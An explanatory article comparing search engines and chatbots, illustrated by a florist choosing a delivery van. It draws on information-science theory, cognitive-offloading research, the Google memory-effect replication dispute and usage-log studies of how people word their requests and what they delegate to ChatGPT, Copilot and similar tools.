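# How conversational AI changes what people ask, what they delegate and what they check

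## What changes when a question goes to a chatbot instead of a search engine

A search engine takes the few words a person types (the query) and returns a ranked list of web pages. A chatbot, or conversational AI, takes a message in everyday language (the prompt) and returns a written answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text. A chatbot keeps track of the conversation, so a person can follow up with a correction or another request. Many results pages now also include an AI summary, an AI-written answer shown alongside the links, as in Google's AI Overviews.

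People come to a search engine or chatbot with something they want to find out or resolve, and the words they type may express only part of it. To get a usable answer, someone has to split up the problem, choose the words, pick the sources, combine them and notice where they disagree. Search engines leave most of this work to the person, while chatbots do much of it themselves.

### One task, two tools

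Suppose a florist wants to start delivering and has to choose a vehicle. Researchers have used a similar task in an experiment comparing search engines and chatbots. The florist types "best small van for deliveries" into a search engine. The results include a dealer's advertisement, a magazine's ranking and a forum for couriers. She learns from the ranking that vans differ in payload, the weight they can legally carry, which she had not thought about. She also learns that an electric van would avoid her city's charge on older diesels.

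She splits her question into separate queries about running costs, second-hand prices and the city's rules, then decides which pages to read closely. The manufacturer of one electric van gives its range as 180 miles, while an owner on the forum reports 120 in winter. Because she has both pages open, she sees the conflict and has to decide how to interpret it. At the end, she herself combines what she has found.

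With a chatbot, a florist might write a single message explaining that she delivers about thirty bouquets a day within ten miles, has £15,000 to spend and has nowhere to charge a vehicle overnight, and asking what she should buy. The chatbot splits the problem into parts and, if it can search the web, writes the queries. *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (White, 2024) describes how the model behind such a system generates internal queries in successive rounds and composes an answer from the pages they retrieve. The florist doesn't choose those pages or combine the information in them herself. She gets a recommendation with reasons, and probably some links.

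The chatbot may report both conflicting figures for the van's range and explain that cold weather shortens it. Or it may give only the 180 miles, in which case the florist has no sign that anyone disagreed and no particular reason to ask.

In exchange, the florist gains more say over what the task is, though she has less over how the system carries it out. White, a researcher at Microsoft, pictures a search task as a tree, with the overall goal at the top, its parts below, and single actions such as queries and clicks at the bottom. A traditional search engine can observe only the actions, while her message to the chatbot includes the goal. White also points out that reading page after page takes time but teaches people about the subject, and that a ready-made answer removes some of the occasion to learn. The florist who spent an evening with the search engine, for example, now knows what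 payload is. White argues from how the systems work, in an article that grew out of a conference talk. The article gives good reasons to expect these effects but does not measure them.

People often use a chatbot and other web pages in the same session. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracked the web browsing of a consenting panel in the United States and Great Britain during February 2026, treating thirty minutes of inactivity as the end of a session. For the average user, 34% of the sessions that included a standalone chatbot had no other web activity. In another 37%, the user visited web pages both before and after using the chatbot, or between its messages. Web activity came only before the chatbot in 18% of sessions and only after it in about 10%.

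So a real florist might well search first and then take what she found to a chatbot. But the tracking software did not record phone apps, and a single session can include unrelated tasks. The figures give the order in which people used the tools, but do not measure whether anyone got a good answer.

### Why asking is hard

Whichever tool she uses, the florist has to put her need into words, and librarians knew how difficult that is long before either tool existed. In the 1960s Robert Taylor, who directed a center for the information sciences at Lehigh University, recorded long interviews with librarians and information specialists about how they work out what a visitor wants. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels of a question, which the florist's case can illustrate:

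- **The visceral need** is the actual need before the person has expressed it, sometimes only a vague dissatisfaction. The florist keeps losing orders to a rival who delivers.
- **The conscious need** is a description in the person's own head, probably rambling and ambiguous. She needs some way of getting flowers to people and cannot go on borrowing her brother's car.
- **The formalized need** is a clear statement of the question in concrete terms. Which vehicle under £15,000 can carry thirty bouquets upright on short trips around town?
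- **The compromised need** is the question as the person presents it to the system, recast to suit what the system can deliver. "Best small van for deliveries."

The typed query leaves out the budget, the bouquets and the short trips. It also rules out options that were still open when she was only thinking about the problem, such as a courier service or a cargo bike, so a search engine that answers the query perfectly won't show her either one.

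A good reference librarian, in Taylor's account, works backwards from the compromised question to the formalized need and, if possible, to the conscious one. The most useful question is usually about purpose, since people often cannot define what they want but can explain why they want it. Librarians told Taylor about one visitor who asked for an address from a directory but needed a search on molds, and another who wanted to verify that a certain place existed but whose real subject was rat repellents. One librarian said that getting the question in writing did not help: "It's the dialogue, the feedback, that is the important thing."

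Taylor's levels are a description of questions rather than a measurement. He called them convenient points along a continuum and noted that no quantitative data on the process existed. The people he interviewed mostly served motivated specialists, who knew roughly what an acceptable answer would look like. A member of the public with a new problem probably has a less clear idea.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks argued in *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982) that an information need begins when a person recognizes that what they know is inadequate for the problem in front of them. They called this an anomalous state of knowledge, or ASK. The person can tell that something is missing but generally cannot specify what would fill the gap, because that is the knowledge they lack.

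This was an argument against the retrieval systems of the day, which worked on what Belkin and colleagues called the best-match principle, that the best response to a request is the text that most closely resembles it. The principle assumes that people can state precisely what information they require, and that a request and a document are the same kind of text. Belkin and colleagues thought both assumptions untenable. The author of a document writes about what they know, while a person making a request has to describe, as well as they can, what they don't know. The florist had never heard of payload before her first search, so she could not have typed the word, and a system that matched only words would have ranked a page about payload low. Search engines have long done more than match words, by suggesting queries and using a person's location and history, but they still start from what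 the person types.

As a remedy, they proposed letting people describe their problem instead of the information they wanted, and letting the person and the system go back and forth. In a design study with 35 people, the researchers judged that ordinary best-match retrieval would suit only two of the participants. They made this judgement intuitively and were proposing an alternative, so the exact number matters less than the finding that it would suit few people.

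A chatbot looks much like the system they had in mind. The florist can describe her shop without knowing the vocabulary of vans, and she can react to the first answer. But the dialogue works only if the missing facts come up, and she may not mention that her garage has a low door. A librarian would ask why she wants a van. A chatbot may ask too, or it may guess the missing facts and answer without asking.

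Specifying a task means stating the goal, its constraints and what would count as success well enough for someone else to act on them. Gaps in the specification matter more when the system does more than provide information. A florist using a search engine could get something useful from a badly specified query because she would correct course as she read. If a chatbot does the whole job for her, she may not discover what she forgot to say until the job is done.

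### Offloading, delegation and overreliance

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the psychological term in its title as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Can you help me?* (Armitage and Redshaw, 2024) points out that people have also always offloaded thinking onto one another, for instance by asking someone to remind them of an errand.

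Whether people offload a task depends on how much mental effort it would otherwise take and how they rate their own abilities, which they can misjudge, according to the summary of Risko and Gilbert's review in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* (2025) cites experiments in which adults offloaded according to how hard they believed a task was and how well they thought they would do unaided, even when those beliefs were inaccurate. People may therefore hand over tasks they would have done well themselves and keep ones they do badly.

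*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (2026) defines offloading broadly, as delegating storage, search or computation to an outside resource. That makes offloading almost the same as delegation. It helps to distinguish the two, and the florist example can illustrate the difference.

She keeps the prices of six vans in a spreadsheet so that she does not have to remember them. This offloading saves her effort, but she still makes every choice herself.

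A van buyer tells a chatbot to pick the three best vans and write to the dealers. This is delegation, which means handing an AI a piece of work, including the choices made along the way. The chatbot decides what "best" means, which vans to leave out and what to tell the dealers about the buyer's budget.

A buyer reads in a chatbot's answer that a van can carry 900 kilograms. She buys it without checking the manufacturer's data sheet, which is one click away and gives the true figure of 600. This is overreliance, which means following an AI's output when it is wrong and a feasible check would have shown that. Both conditions matter, because trusting a correct figure would have done her no harm, and it would be unfair to blame her for not checking if no reasonable check had existed.

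People can delegate a lot to an AI without overrelying on it. For example, a florist who delegates the whole search but then looks up the payload is relying on the AI sensibly. Looking it up is verification, or checking, which means testing an answer against a source, a calculation, a trial run or one's own knowledge before relying on it. Supervision is broader than checking and means judging the AI's work, correcting it, and deciding whether anyone may use the result or let the AI continue. The psychologists Shaw and Nave use a stronger term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

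### The earlier dispute about search engines and memory

Researchers had a similar argument about search engines, and how it turned out is a useful warning. *Google Effects on Memory*, a 2011 paper in *Science* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, reported from four experiments that people who expected to have future access to information remembered less of it and more about where to find it. It also reported that hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. According to a McGill University article on "digital amnesia", the paper concluded that the internet had become a form of transactive memory. Couples use this kind of memory when they divide up what they remember, so that a husband asks his wife for a friend's birthday.

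The evidence for the trivia claim came from a version of the Stroop task, a standard test of attention. Participants answered easy or hard questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key for the color. If a word's meaning is already on someone's mind, it distracts them and slows their response. After hard questions, participants responded more slowly to words such as "Google" and "browser".

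The experiment by Sparrow and her colleagues failed to replicate when Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 prominent experiments for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. About 62% of the 21 held up. For Sparrow's experiment, FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public record of replications, gives p-values of 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds together, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

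Sparrow objected to the replication's design. In the original, participants had to remember a new six-digit number for every word, whereas the replication gave them one number per block. The replication also repeated words, and some of its vocabulary dated from 2006. The replicators had asked the original authors for materials and received none. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, tried to address these objections by using newer words, showing each one once and giving a new number every time. Among the 89 people included in the analysis, hard questions did not slow responses to internet words. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

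Neither attempt addressed the claim about memory itself, which has held up better. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reports that some researchers could not find the effect. A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz then found it in 2021 after adding a practice round. People remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only if the practice round had shown them that the computer saved reliably. *Digital amnesia* (2026) reports a related effect, in which people who took a screenshot of an artwork remembered it much less well than people who only looked at it.

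Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. That average deserves caution because individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, on a scale where 0.8 counts as large, and the studies measured different things, including recall, brain activity and people's confidence in their own memory. The review also left out unpublished work, where null results are more common.

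The findings that survive show that people put less effort into remembering something when they trust they can get it back, which is a narrower claim than the popular idea that Google ruins memory. The Santa Cruz result suggests that this trust follows experience, which seems a reasonable way to treat any store of information. The laboratory tests covered particular facts and files over a short time, so they cannot show a general decline in memory. They also provide little evidence about judgement, since a person with a search engine still has to read the pages and decide what to believe. A chatbot can do that reading and judging too, and the memory experiments don't show what happens when it does.

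### Three predictions

If chatbots shift work in the way the florist's case suggests, it should show up in what people do.

People are likely to tell a chatbot more about their purpose, circumstances and constraints than they would tell a search engine for the same task, because a chatbot can use that information. Longer prompts are weak evidence of this, since someone can paste in a ten-page contract without explaining what they want from it. The prediction would be doubtful if prompts turned out to contain as little of this information as queries, or if the extra words were mostly pasted text and politeness. It would also be doubtful if people had begun typing equally full descriptions into search engines, because the change would then not be due to the chatbot.

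People will probably also delegate larger tasks to chatbots, asking for a comparison, a decision or a finished letter where they once looked for a page. Usage records full of single-fact questions, with no growth in larger requests over the years, would be evidence against this. So would signs that people do the comparing themselves and use the chatbot only for a small last step. The browsing data from Iannelli and Ai don't show whether people delegate the comparison or do it themselves. Someone who turns to a chatbot after an hour on the web may want a quick opinion on a shortlist, or may want help turning a dozen open tabs into a decision.

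White expected people to bring more complex tasks to these systems as they learned what the systems could do, which complicates both predictions. Harder tasks call for longer requests and more delegation even if people's habits haven't changed, so the most convincing comparisons give people the same task with different tools.

Finally, using a chatbot should reduce checking. The chatbot combines information into one answer, which may hide disagreements that might have prompted a second look. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* (2026) adds that people who have not filtered the information or built the framework themselves have less to go on when monitoring their own thinking, and that an AI that seems reliable gives them less reason to try. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* points out that people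 could instead put the effort they save into comparing claims and testing assumptions. The prediction would be wrong if people using a chatbot verified answers as often as people using a search engine on the same task, or caught as many errors.

Checking is hard to count. If the florist phones a dealer to confirm a payload figure, no browsing log will record the call. Measuring a fall in checking also requires a baseline, since people didn't check everything they found through search engines. Less checking is not harmful in itself, because someone who stops double-checking a source that is nearly always right may be using their attention well. To find overreliance, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong and they know the person could have found out.

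## How people word their requests: evidence from usage records

People generally write longer messages to chatbots than to search engines. How much longer depends on the product, the task and the kind of average reported. The evidence comes from sources such as company logs, browsing data from people who let a research firm track them, and chat histories that users share or donate. Researchers can use these records to test the prediction that people tell a chatbot more about what they need.

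### How long queries and prompts are

Search queries used to be very short. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites a 2009 analysis by Bendersky and Croft of about 15 million queries sent to Microsoft's MSN search engine over a month. The queries averaged 2.4 words, and 90.3% had fewer than five. Google queries now average about four words, according to *Google AI Mode's Early Adoption and SEO Impact* (2025), for which Yudina and Drozdov analysed almost 69 million US desktop sessions for Semrush, which sells marketing software. Google ignores every word after the 32nd, according to *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), so most of a pasted page of background would have no effect on the search.

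AI Mode, a version of Google search that answers in AI-written text and accepts follow-up questions, falls in between. Yudina and Drozdov measured an average of 7.2 words per query there, a little less than twice the length of an ordinary query. Google says AI Mode queries are three times as long as ordinary ones, both in its chief executive's remarks for the *Q4 earnings call* and in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, a post by a company vice president (Mohan, 2026). The Semrush data come from May to July 2025, when AI Mode was new and at most about 1% of Google sessions used it. People may have started writing longer queries once they got used to it, or Semrush and Google may have measured different groups of people.

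Published averages for ChatGPT differ much more. Semrush calculated the lowest from about 80 million lines of browsing data from the second half of 2024. Similarweb, which sells web-traffic data, gives a much higher figure. Aigazine reports Similarweb's average for AI Mode. Search Engine Journal reports the highest figures for everyday use. Semrush also analysed 5,054 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Analysis Sheds New Light Into People's Behavior, Intent* gives the mean and median for them.

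| Tool | Average length in words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | 4.0 | Yudina and Drozdov |
| Google AI Mode | 7.2 | Yudina and Drozdov |
| Google AI Mode | 10.4 | Aigazine, from Similarweb |
| ChatGPT with web search on | 4.2 | Semrush |
| ChatGPT with web search off | 23 | Semrush |
| ChatGPT | about 60 | Similarweb |
| ChatGPT | 80 (US), 91 (UK) | Search Engine Journal |
| ChatGPT, shared conversations | 86 (median 15) | MediaPost |

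A few very long messages can raise the mean a lot. The longest prompt in Semrush's browsing data had 2,712 words, equal to 118 prompts of average length combined, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT growing as a traffic referrer, reshaping search behavior*. In the shared conversations, half the messages had 15 words or fewer, even though the mean was 86. People chose which of those conversations to make public, so the sample may not be typical, but an ordinary user's message is probably closer to 15 words than to 60 or 80.

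Words and characters are also easy to confuse when one report cites another's figure. Similarweb's figure of 60 is in words. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), which describes a 13-week trial of a chatbot for legal questions, reports message length in characters, with a median of 117 and a mean of almost 224. At about six characters per word, including the space, the median message had around 20 words.

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) compares queries on Semantic Scholar, an ordinary search engine for academic papers, with queries on two AI tools from the Allen Institute for AI. Queries averaged about 5 words on Semantic Scholar, 17 on the tool that finds papers and 37 on the tool that writes reports with citations. The longer queries also contained more explicit constraints, such as a research method or a date range.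 The average was 0.15 constraints per query on Semantic Scholar, 0.60 on the paper-finding tool and 0.82 on the report-writing tool.

The number of constraints therefore rose roughly in proportion to the length of the request. This is better evidence than length alone that people specify more when the system can use the extra detail, at least among researchers who agreed to share their data. Some of the extra length still came from users pasting in text, sometimes whole paragraphs of a draft, before asking their question.

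### Requests spread over several messages

People can also add to a request in later messages, so the number of words per message doesn't measure the whole request. But many conversations are short. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that conversations shared by users had a median of three exchanges on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one on Perplexity, an AI search service. The means for the first three were higher, between 6.2 and 11.2, because some conversations were very long.

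In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured how much of a request the last message contains. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, an AI-search company. The result matters commercially because firms that monitor how chatbots talk about brands often send one isolated prompt and record the answer. The study used 8,133 English conversations, each with at least two user messages. Of these, 670 came from a private commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset for which researchers recruited people in many countries to talk to various language models.

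Tannenbaum wrote rules that look for nine types of content in a message: budget, location, use case, required attribute, time, alternatives, correction, comparison, and a request for an explanation or evidence. The rules respond only to explicit wording, such as "budget", "nearby" or "weekend". Let S be the set of types that appear anywhere in the earlier messages, and D the set that appear in the last one. Two further sets follow from these:

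- **H = S \ D** is what stays in the history, meaning the types that the person mentioned earlier and did not repeat in the last message.
- **A = D \ S** is what the last message adds, meaning the types that appear there for the first time.

In an example Tannenbaum made up, a person first asks for help choosing a light laptop for travel, which gives a use case and an attribute. They then set a limit of $900 and ask for good Linux support, which adds a budget and another attribute. Their last message is "Not that one. Which is better?" Someone who saw only that message would not know it was about a laptop. S contains use case, attribute and budget, while D contains correction and comparison. The two sets don't overlap, so the three earlier types appear only in the history and the last message adds two new ones.

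In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM conversations, the last message left out at least one type that the person had mentioned earlier. It added a new type in 17.9% and 19.3%, respectively. Among conversations where the rules detected anything, about 26% in each collection had a last message that covered every type. Omissions were more common in longer conversations. In the commercial collection, the last message omitted something in 36.5% of conversations with two user messages and 72.2% of those with five or more.

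Last messages tend to be short compared with the whole conversation, so Tannenbaum checked whether length alone could explain the vocabulary missing from them. In the commercial conversations, the last message contained a median of 35.6% of the person's distinct content words. Drawing the same number of words at random from all of that person's messages would be expected to give 34.4%. For PRISM, the figures were 36.4% and 35.6%. Length therefore explains almost all of the missing vocabulary, so it is not a sign that people had changed the subject.

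This check covered vocabulary, not the nine types. A short message has less room for a budget or a location, so length probably explains part of the 50.3% too. But the figure hardly changed when Tannenbaum excluded last messages that only closed the conversation or had fewer than three content words.

Leaving things out of a later message is usually sensible, because the chatbot still has the earlier ones. The rules don't detect whether an old requirement still applies, and Tannenbaum did not send the last messages on their own to see whether the answers changed. The finding does mean that the average message understates how much some people tell a chatbot. But because every conversation in the study had several messages, it doesn't show that half of all chatbot requests depend on earlier ones.

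Search engine users also express their needs over several queries. Yudina and Drozdov found that an average AI Mode session had two to three queries, and an ordinary Google session had about twice as many. A fair comparison would therefore be between whole conversations and whole series of searches, but the published averages aren't calculated that way.

Some of what people add later is a response to the chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the histories of 300 people who had requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. In 18.3% of exchanges, the participant followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed. The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the study period, December 2022 to January 2026. The donors had at least 100 conversations each, so they were heavier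 users than most. If a budget first appears in the third message, the person may have had it in mind from the start or thought about it only because ChatGPT asked.

### Keyword habits in chatbots

Many people type the same words into a chatbot that they would have typed into Google, especially when they want to buy something or find a local business. The marketing firm Sagapixel watched people use ChatGPT to find dentists, dermatologists and similar services. In *75% of ChatGPT users rely on 'keywords' for local services*, published in Search Engine Land, the firm's founder reports that 75% of the sessions included at least one keyword prompt, such as "dentist 11214", and that 45% had no follow-up. The researchers asked participants to start on ChatGPT, so some might normally have used a search engine. The firm also sells search marketing, so it benefits if keywords remain important.

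Even so, "dentist 11214" is a reasonable request. It gives the service and the postcode, which may be all the person cares about, and a longer message would take more effort without necessarily getting a better list.

The marketing firm Stella Rising surveyed 524 people who used AI chatbots and asked what they would type if they needed new shoes. The median answer was eight words long, according to Search Engine Land's *How real people actually prompt AI*, and some people wrote only "Nike" or "Tennis shoes". About 30% of the prompts looked like search keywords. The share was around 50% in the firm's earlier survey, but that survey covered a much smaller panel of people interested in beauty products, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

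The newer survey also found that 32% of prompts included something personal, such as a shoe size or a job that involves standing all day, and 28% mentioned price. So a short prompt can still contain the most important constraint. But respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and they may write differently when they are actually shopping for shoes.

A job site offers a closer comparison, because people come to it with much the same need whichever search box they use. *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search* (2026) compares the site's classic search with a newer version that handles full sentences. The median query had two words in both, so the ability to handle a full description did not by itself get most people to write one. Only the longest queries differed much. Among paying members, the longest 1% started at 11 words in the classic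 search and at 18 in the new one.

*Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for complicated searches for research data wrote prompts averaging about 22 words in one task and 34 in another. Goodwin, in *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*, reports a Semrush analysis in which 65% to 85% of ChatGPT prompts did not match any standard search keyword. Many of those prompts could still have been worded like keyword searches, since even a three-word prompt can fail to match a list of keywords.

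People who write keywords may also keep doing so. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months in 2024, using average sentence length as a rough measure of message complexity. Individual users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex. The change across all users was about three times as large, mostly because people who joined later wrote differently from those who joined earlier. Frequent users wrote more complex messages than occasional users, but they had done so from early on.

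Other studies also found stable habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), an analysis of chat logs from about 8,000 users, concludes that people come to a new system with strong expectations about how to format a prompt. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) reports that frequent search engine users refined their prompts carefully but made few changes to their structure. Haddad and colleagues found that keyword queries remained common on their AI tools even among people who had sent more than ten queries.

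### Chatbots now write the search queries

When a chatbot searches the web, it usually sends the search engine different words from the ones the person typed. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected donated histories from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the chatbots' search queries. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the chatbots' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The queries were still longer than the ones people traditionally type. A study by the marketing agency Nectiv found that ChatGPT's queries averaged 5.48 words, according to Hospitality Today's *ChatGPT performs a search in nearly one-third of prompts* (2025).

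These prompts were much longer than the 4.2 words that Semrush found for ChatGPT with web search on. The Semrush data are from late 2024, when search in ChatGPT was new and people could switch it on for a quick lookup. Chatbots now often search automatically in the middle of a longer conversation, which may account for much of the difference.

A chatbot typically writes several search queries for one prompt, with medians ranging from two for Claude to four for Grok. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several at once, whereas Claude sent one, read the results and then wrote the next. In the first round, about 30% of the query terms appeared in the latest prompt and about 80% in the conversation history, with some terms in both. This fits Tannenbaum's finding that the last message often leaves out something the person said earlier. In later rounds, the chatbots took more of their terms from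 the pages they had just found, and their queries became more specific about dates, places and names. A florist using a search engine does the same when she reads "payload" on one page and types it into her next query.

Users thus delegate the wording of the search to the chatbot. In Taylor's terms, the chatbot now writes the compromised version of the need, recast to suit what the search engine can deliver. Suppose it turns the florist's long message into "best small electric van 2026", leaving out her budget and the fact that she has nowhere to charge a vehicle overnight. The chatbot may still take both into account when it reads the results, but it will be choosing from pages it found without them. Amani and colleagues measured how much the chatbots shortened requests but not whether they kept the important requirements, so it is unclear how often this causes a problem.

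The chatbot also determines whether a web search takes place. When the researchers sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat used web search on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the variation comes from the companies' instructions to their models. OpenAI's o4-mini used web search on 634 of the prompts under its own instructions, but on only 478 when the researchers gave it GPT-5.3-chat's instructions.

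The search engines behind the chatbots also differ. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but they did not appear in Claude's results. The same request can therefore produce answers based on quite different material, depending on the chatbot.

### Why longer prompts don't prove that chatbots changed people

People ask chatbots for things they wouldn't expect from a search engine, such as a wedding speech. These requests raise the average length of chatbot messages without any change in how people look for information. Semrush found that ChatGPT users wrote 23 words on average with web search off and about four with it on, which is no more than they write to Google. Search Engine Journal reports an average of about 38 words for informational prompts, less than half its average for all prompts. Much of the gap in length between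 chatbots and search engines therefore probably comes from the task, and Suri and colleagues did find more complex tasks in Copilot conversations than in Bing searches.

Collections of conversations also differ in whose chats they contain. Many researchers rely on WildChat, a public collection from users who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains an unusual number of very proficient users and many automated requests that repeat the same template. Karnam and colleagues counted 6.0 exchanges per conversation among their donors and 1.7 in WildChat, so an analyst could draw quite different conclusions from the two collections about how people talk to the same company's models.

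Search queries have also been getting longer. On Semantic Scholar, the average rose from 4.8 words in 2022 to more than six in 2025, and the share of queries with at least one constraint rose from 7% to 10%. Haddad and colleagues suspect that AI tools have raised people's expectations of search. If so, comparing search with chatbots today would understate the influence of chatbots, because they have already changed how people search. But Bendersky and Croft had already seen queries getting longer by 2009, so some of the increase might have happened without AI tools.

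A person may also write a fuller prompt because they searched first, as many in Iannelli and Ai's browsing panel did, and so know which details matter and what to call them. Separating these explanations requires an experiment, because usage records cannot do it, however many conversations they contain.

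## What people hand over: evidence from usage records

Prompt length is a poor measure of how much work a person hands over. Someone who types "Fix this" under a pasted spreadsheet delegates more than someone who asks a long question about how sales tax works. Researchers study delegation by looking at the task in each conversation. They usually have a language model label the conversations, because there are too many for people to read and the contents are private.

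The resulting statistics support the prediction that people hand larger tasks to chatbots than to search engines. It is harder to tell whether chatbot users delegate more than they used to, partly because much of the work has moved to products that the main statistics leave out.

### Bing's chatbot and Bing search in 2023

*The Use of Generative Search Engines for Knowledge Work and Complex Tasks* (Suri, Counts and colleagues, 2024) compares almost 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, one of the first public chatbots that could search the web, to a similar number of Bing search sessions. Both samples come from the same eight weeks in the summer of 2023 and include only people who had logged in to a Microsoft account.

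To score complexity, the researchers asked how demanding the person's main task would be for a human working without AI. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, assign each task to one of six levels, using a scheme that Anderson and Krathwohl devised for classifying what students learn. The florist who needs a delivery van could have a task at every level:

- **Remember:** find a van's payload.
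- **Understand:** get an explanation of why cold weather shortens an electric van's range.
- **Apply:** use a loan formula to work out her monthly payments.
- **Analyze:** break down the running costs of three vans.
- **Evaluate:** judge which van suits her shop best.
- **Create:** write a plan for the delivery service.

The top four levels accounted for 37.0% of Copilot conversations and 13.4% of search sessions. Suri and Counts also labelled 100 Copilot conversations by hand. Their average agreement with GPT-4 was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so GPT-4's labels for the conversations seem fairly reliable.

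Search sessions are harder to judge. Many queries are a single word, and the researchers note that even the topic is often difficult to infer. If a florist compares vans in her head as she searches, GPT-4 has only her simple queries to judge from and could easily score the session as "remember". If she asks Copilot to compare the vans, the comparison appears in the record.

The gap between 13.4% and 37.0% is therefore good evidence that people ask a chatbot to do more of the thinking. It is weaker evidence that they have taken on harder problems, since some may already have been solving the same problems with a search engine.

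Suri and colleagues also found that 72.9% of Copilot conversations were on topics they counted as knowledge work, such as programming, law and academic writing, compared with 37% of search sessions. The figures are rough because the researchers classified whole topics rather than individual conversations. For example, they counted translation as knowledge work, although GPT-4 put fewer than half of the translation conversations in that category.

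Users seemed more satisfied when Copilot completed a complex task than when it completed a simple one, which would give them a reason to bring it complex tasks more often. But GPT-4 inferred their satisfaction from the conversation, so the result doesn't show whether the work was good. The data also come from the chatbot's first months, when many users were probably still trying it out.

Even a complex conversation may involve little delegation if the person does most of the work. *Working with AI*, another Microsoft study, covers 200,000 Copilot conversations and separates the activity people wanted help with from the activity the AI performed. If the florist asks how to register a van, for instance, she registers it and the AI only explains how. People most often wanted help gathering information and writing, while the AI most often provided information, wrote, taught and advised. Writing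 is on both lists, so people often do hand it over, but teaching and advising leave the person with something to do afterwards.

### Asking, doing and expressing in ChatGPT

In September 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper by OpenAI and economists at Harvard and Duke. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, describes it as the largest study of consumer use up to that time. A language model sorted messages by what the person wanted, using three categories that OpenAI defines in *Signals individual data* (2026). "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, and "doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. "Expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting either.

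*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Among work messages, doing was more common, at 56%. Chatterji and colleagues also found that the share of doing messages had declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if consumers were steadily handing over more tasks.

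Doing is the closest of the three categories to delegation, but the two only partly overlap. "Translate this label into French" counts as doing, although it leaves the chatbot few choices. "Which of these vans should I buy?" probably counts as asking, but a florist who follows the answer has delegated the whole decision. Doing could therefore fall even as people leave more decisions to ChatGPT.

OpenAI now publishes monthly data based on the same classification instructions. The data cover a million consumer messages a month from adults. Rijo (2026) examined the October 2026 release in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, an article for PPC Land, a news site about advertising.

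| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related requests of any kind | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Writing and programming are the clearest cases of handing over a piece of work. Their shares of requests fell relative to that of practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions. But the total number of requests was growing. If it rose by more than 60% between July 2024 and September 2026, people made more writing requests than before, despite the smaller share. The total would have to have almost tripled for requests for programming, maths and data analysis to have increased too.

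The mix of users also changed. The share of requests from adults under 25 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. Someone who joined in 2026 to ask about recipes lowers the share of writing requests even if everyone else's habits stay the same.

The method has also changed. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that OpenAI more than tripled the monthly sample and restated the earlier months. In the 2025 paper, more than 70% of requests were unrelated to work by June 2025. The restated series gives 67.8% for September 2026. A reader who compared the two figures could mistake the change of method for a rise in the share of work requests.

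People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). This difference doesn't show a change over time, although OpenAI presents it as part of a shift from finding answers to getting things done. Work's share of consumer requests has fallen since 2024, so the difference would, if anything, tend to reduce the overall share of doing.

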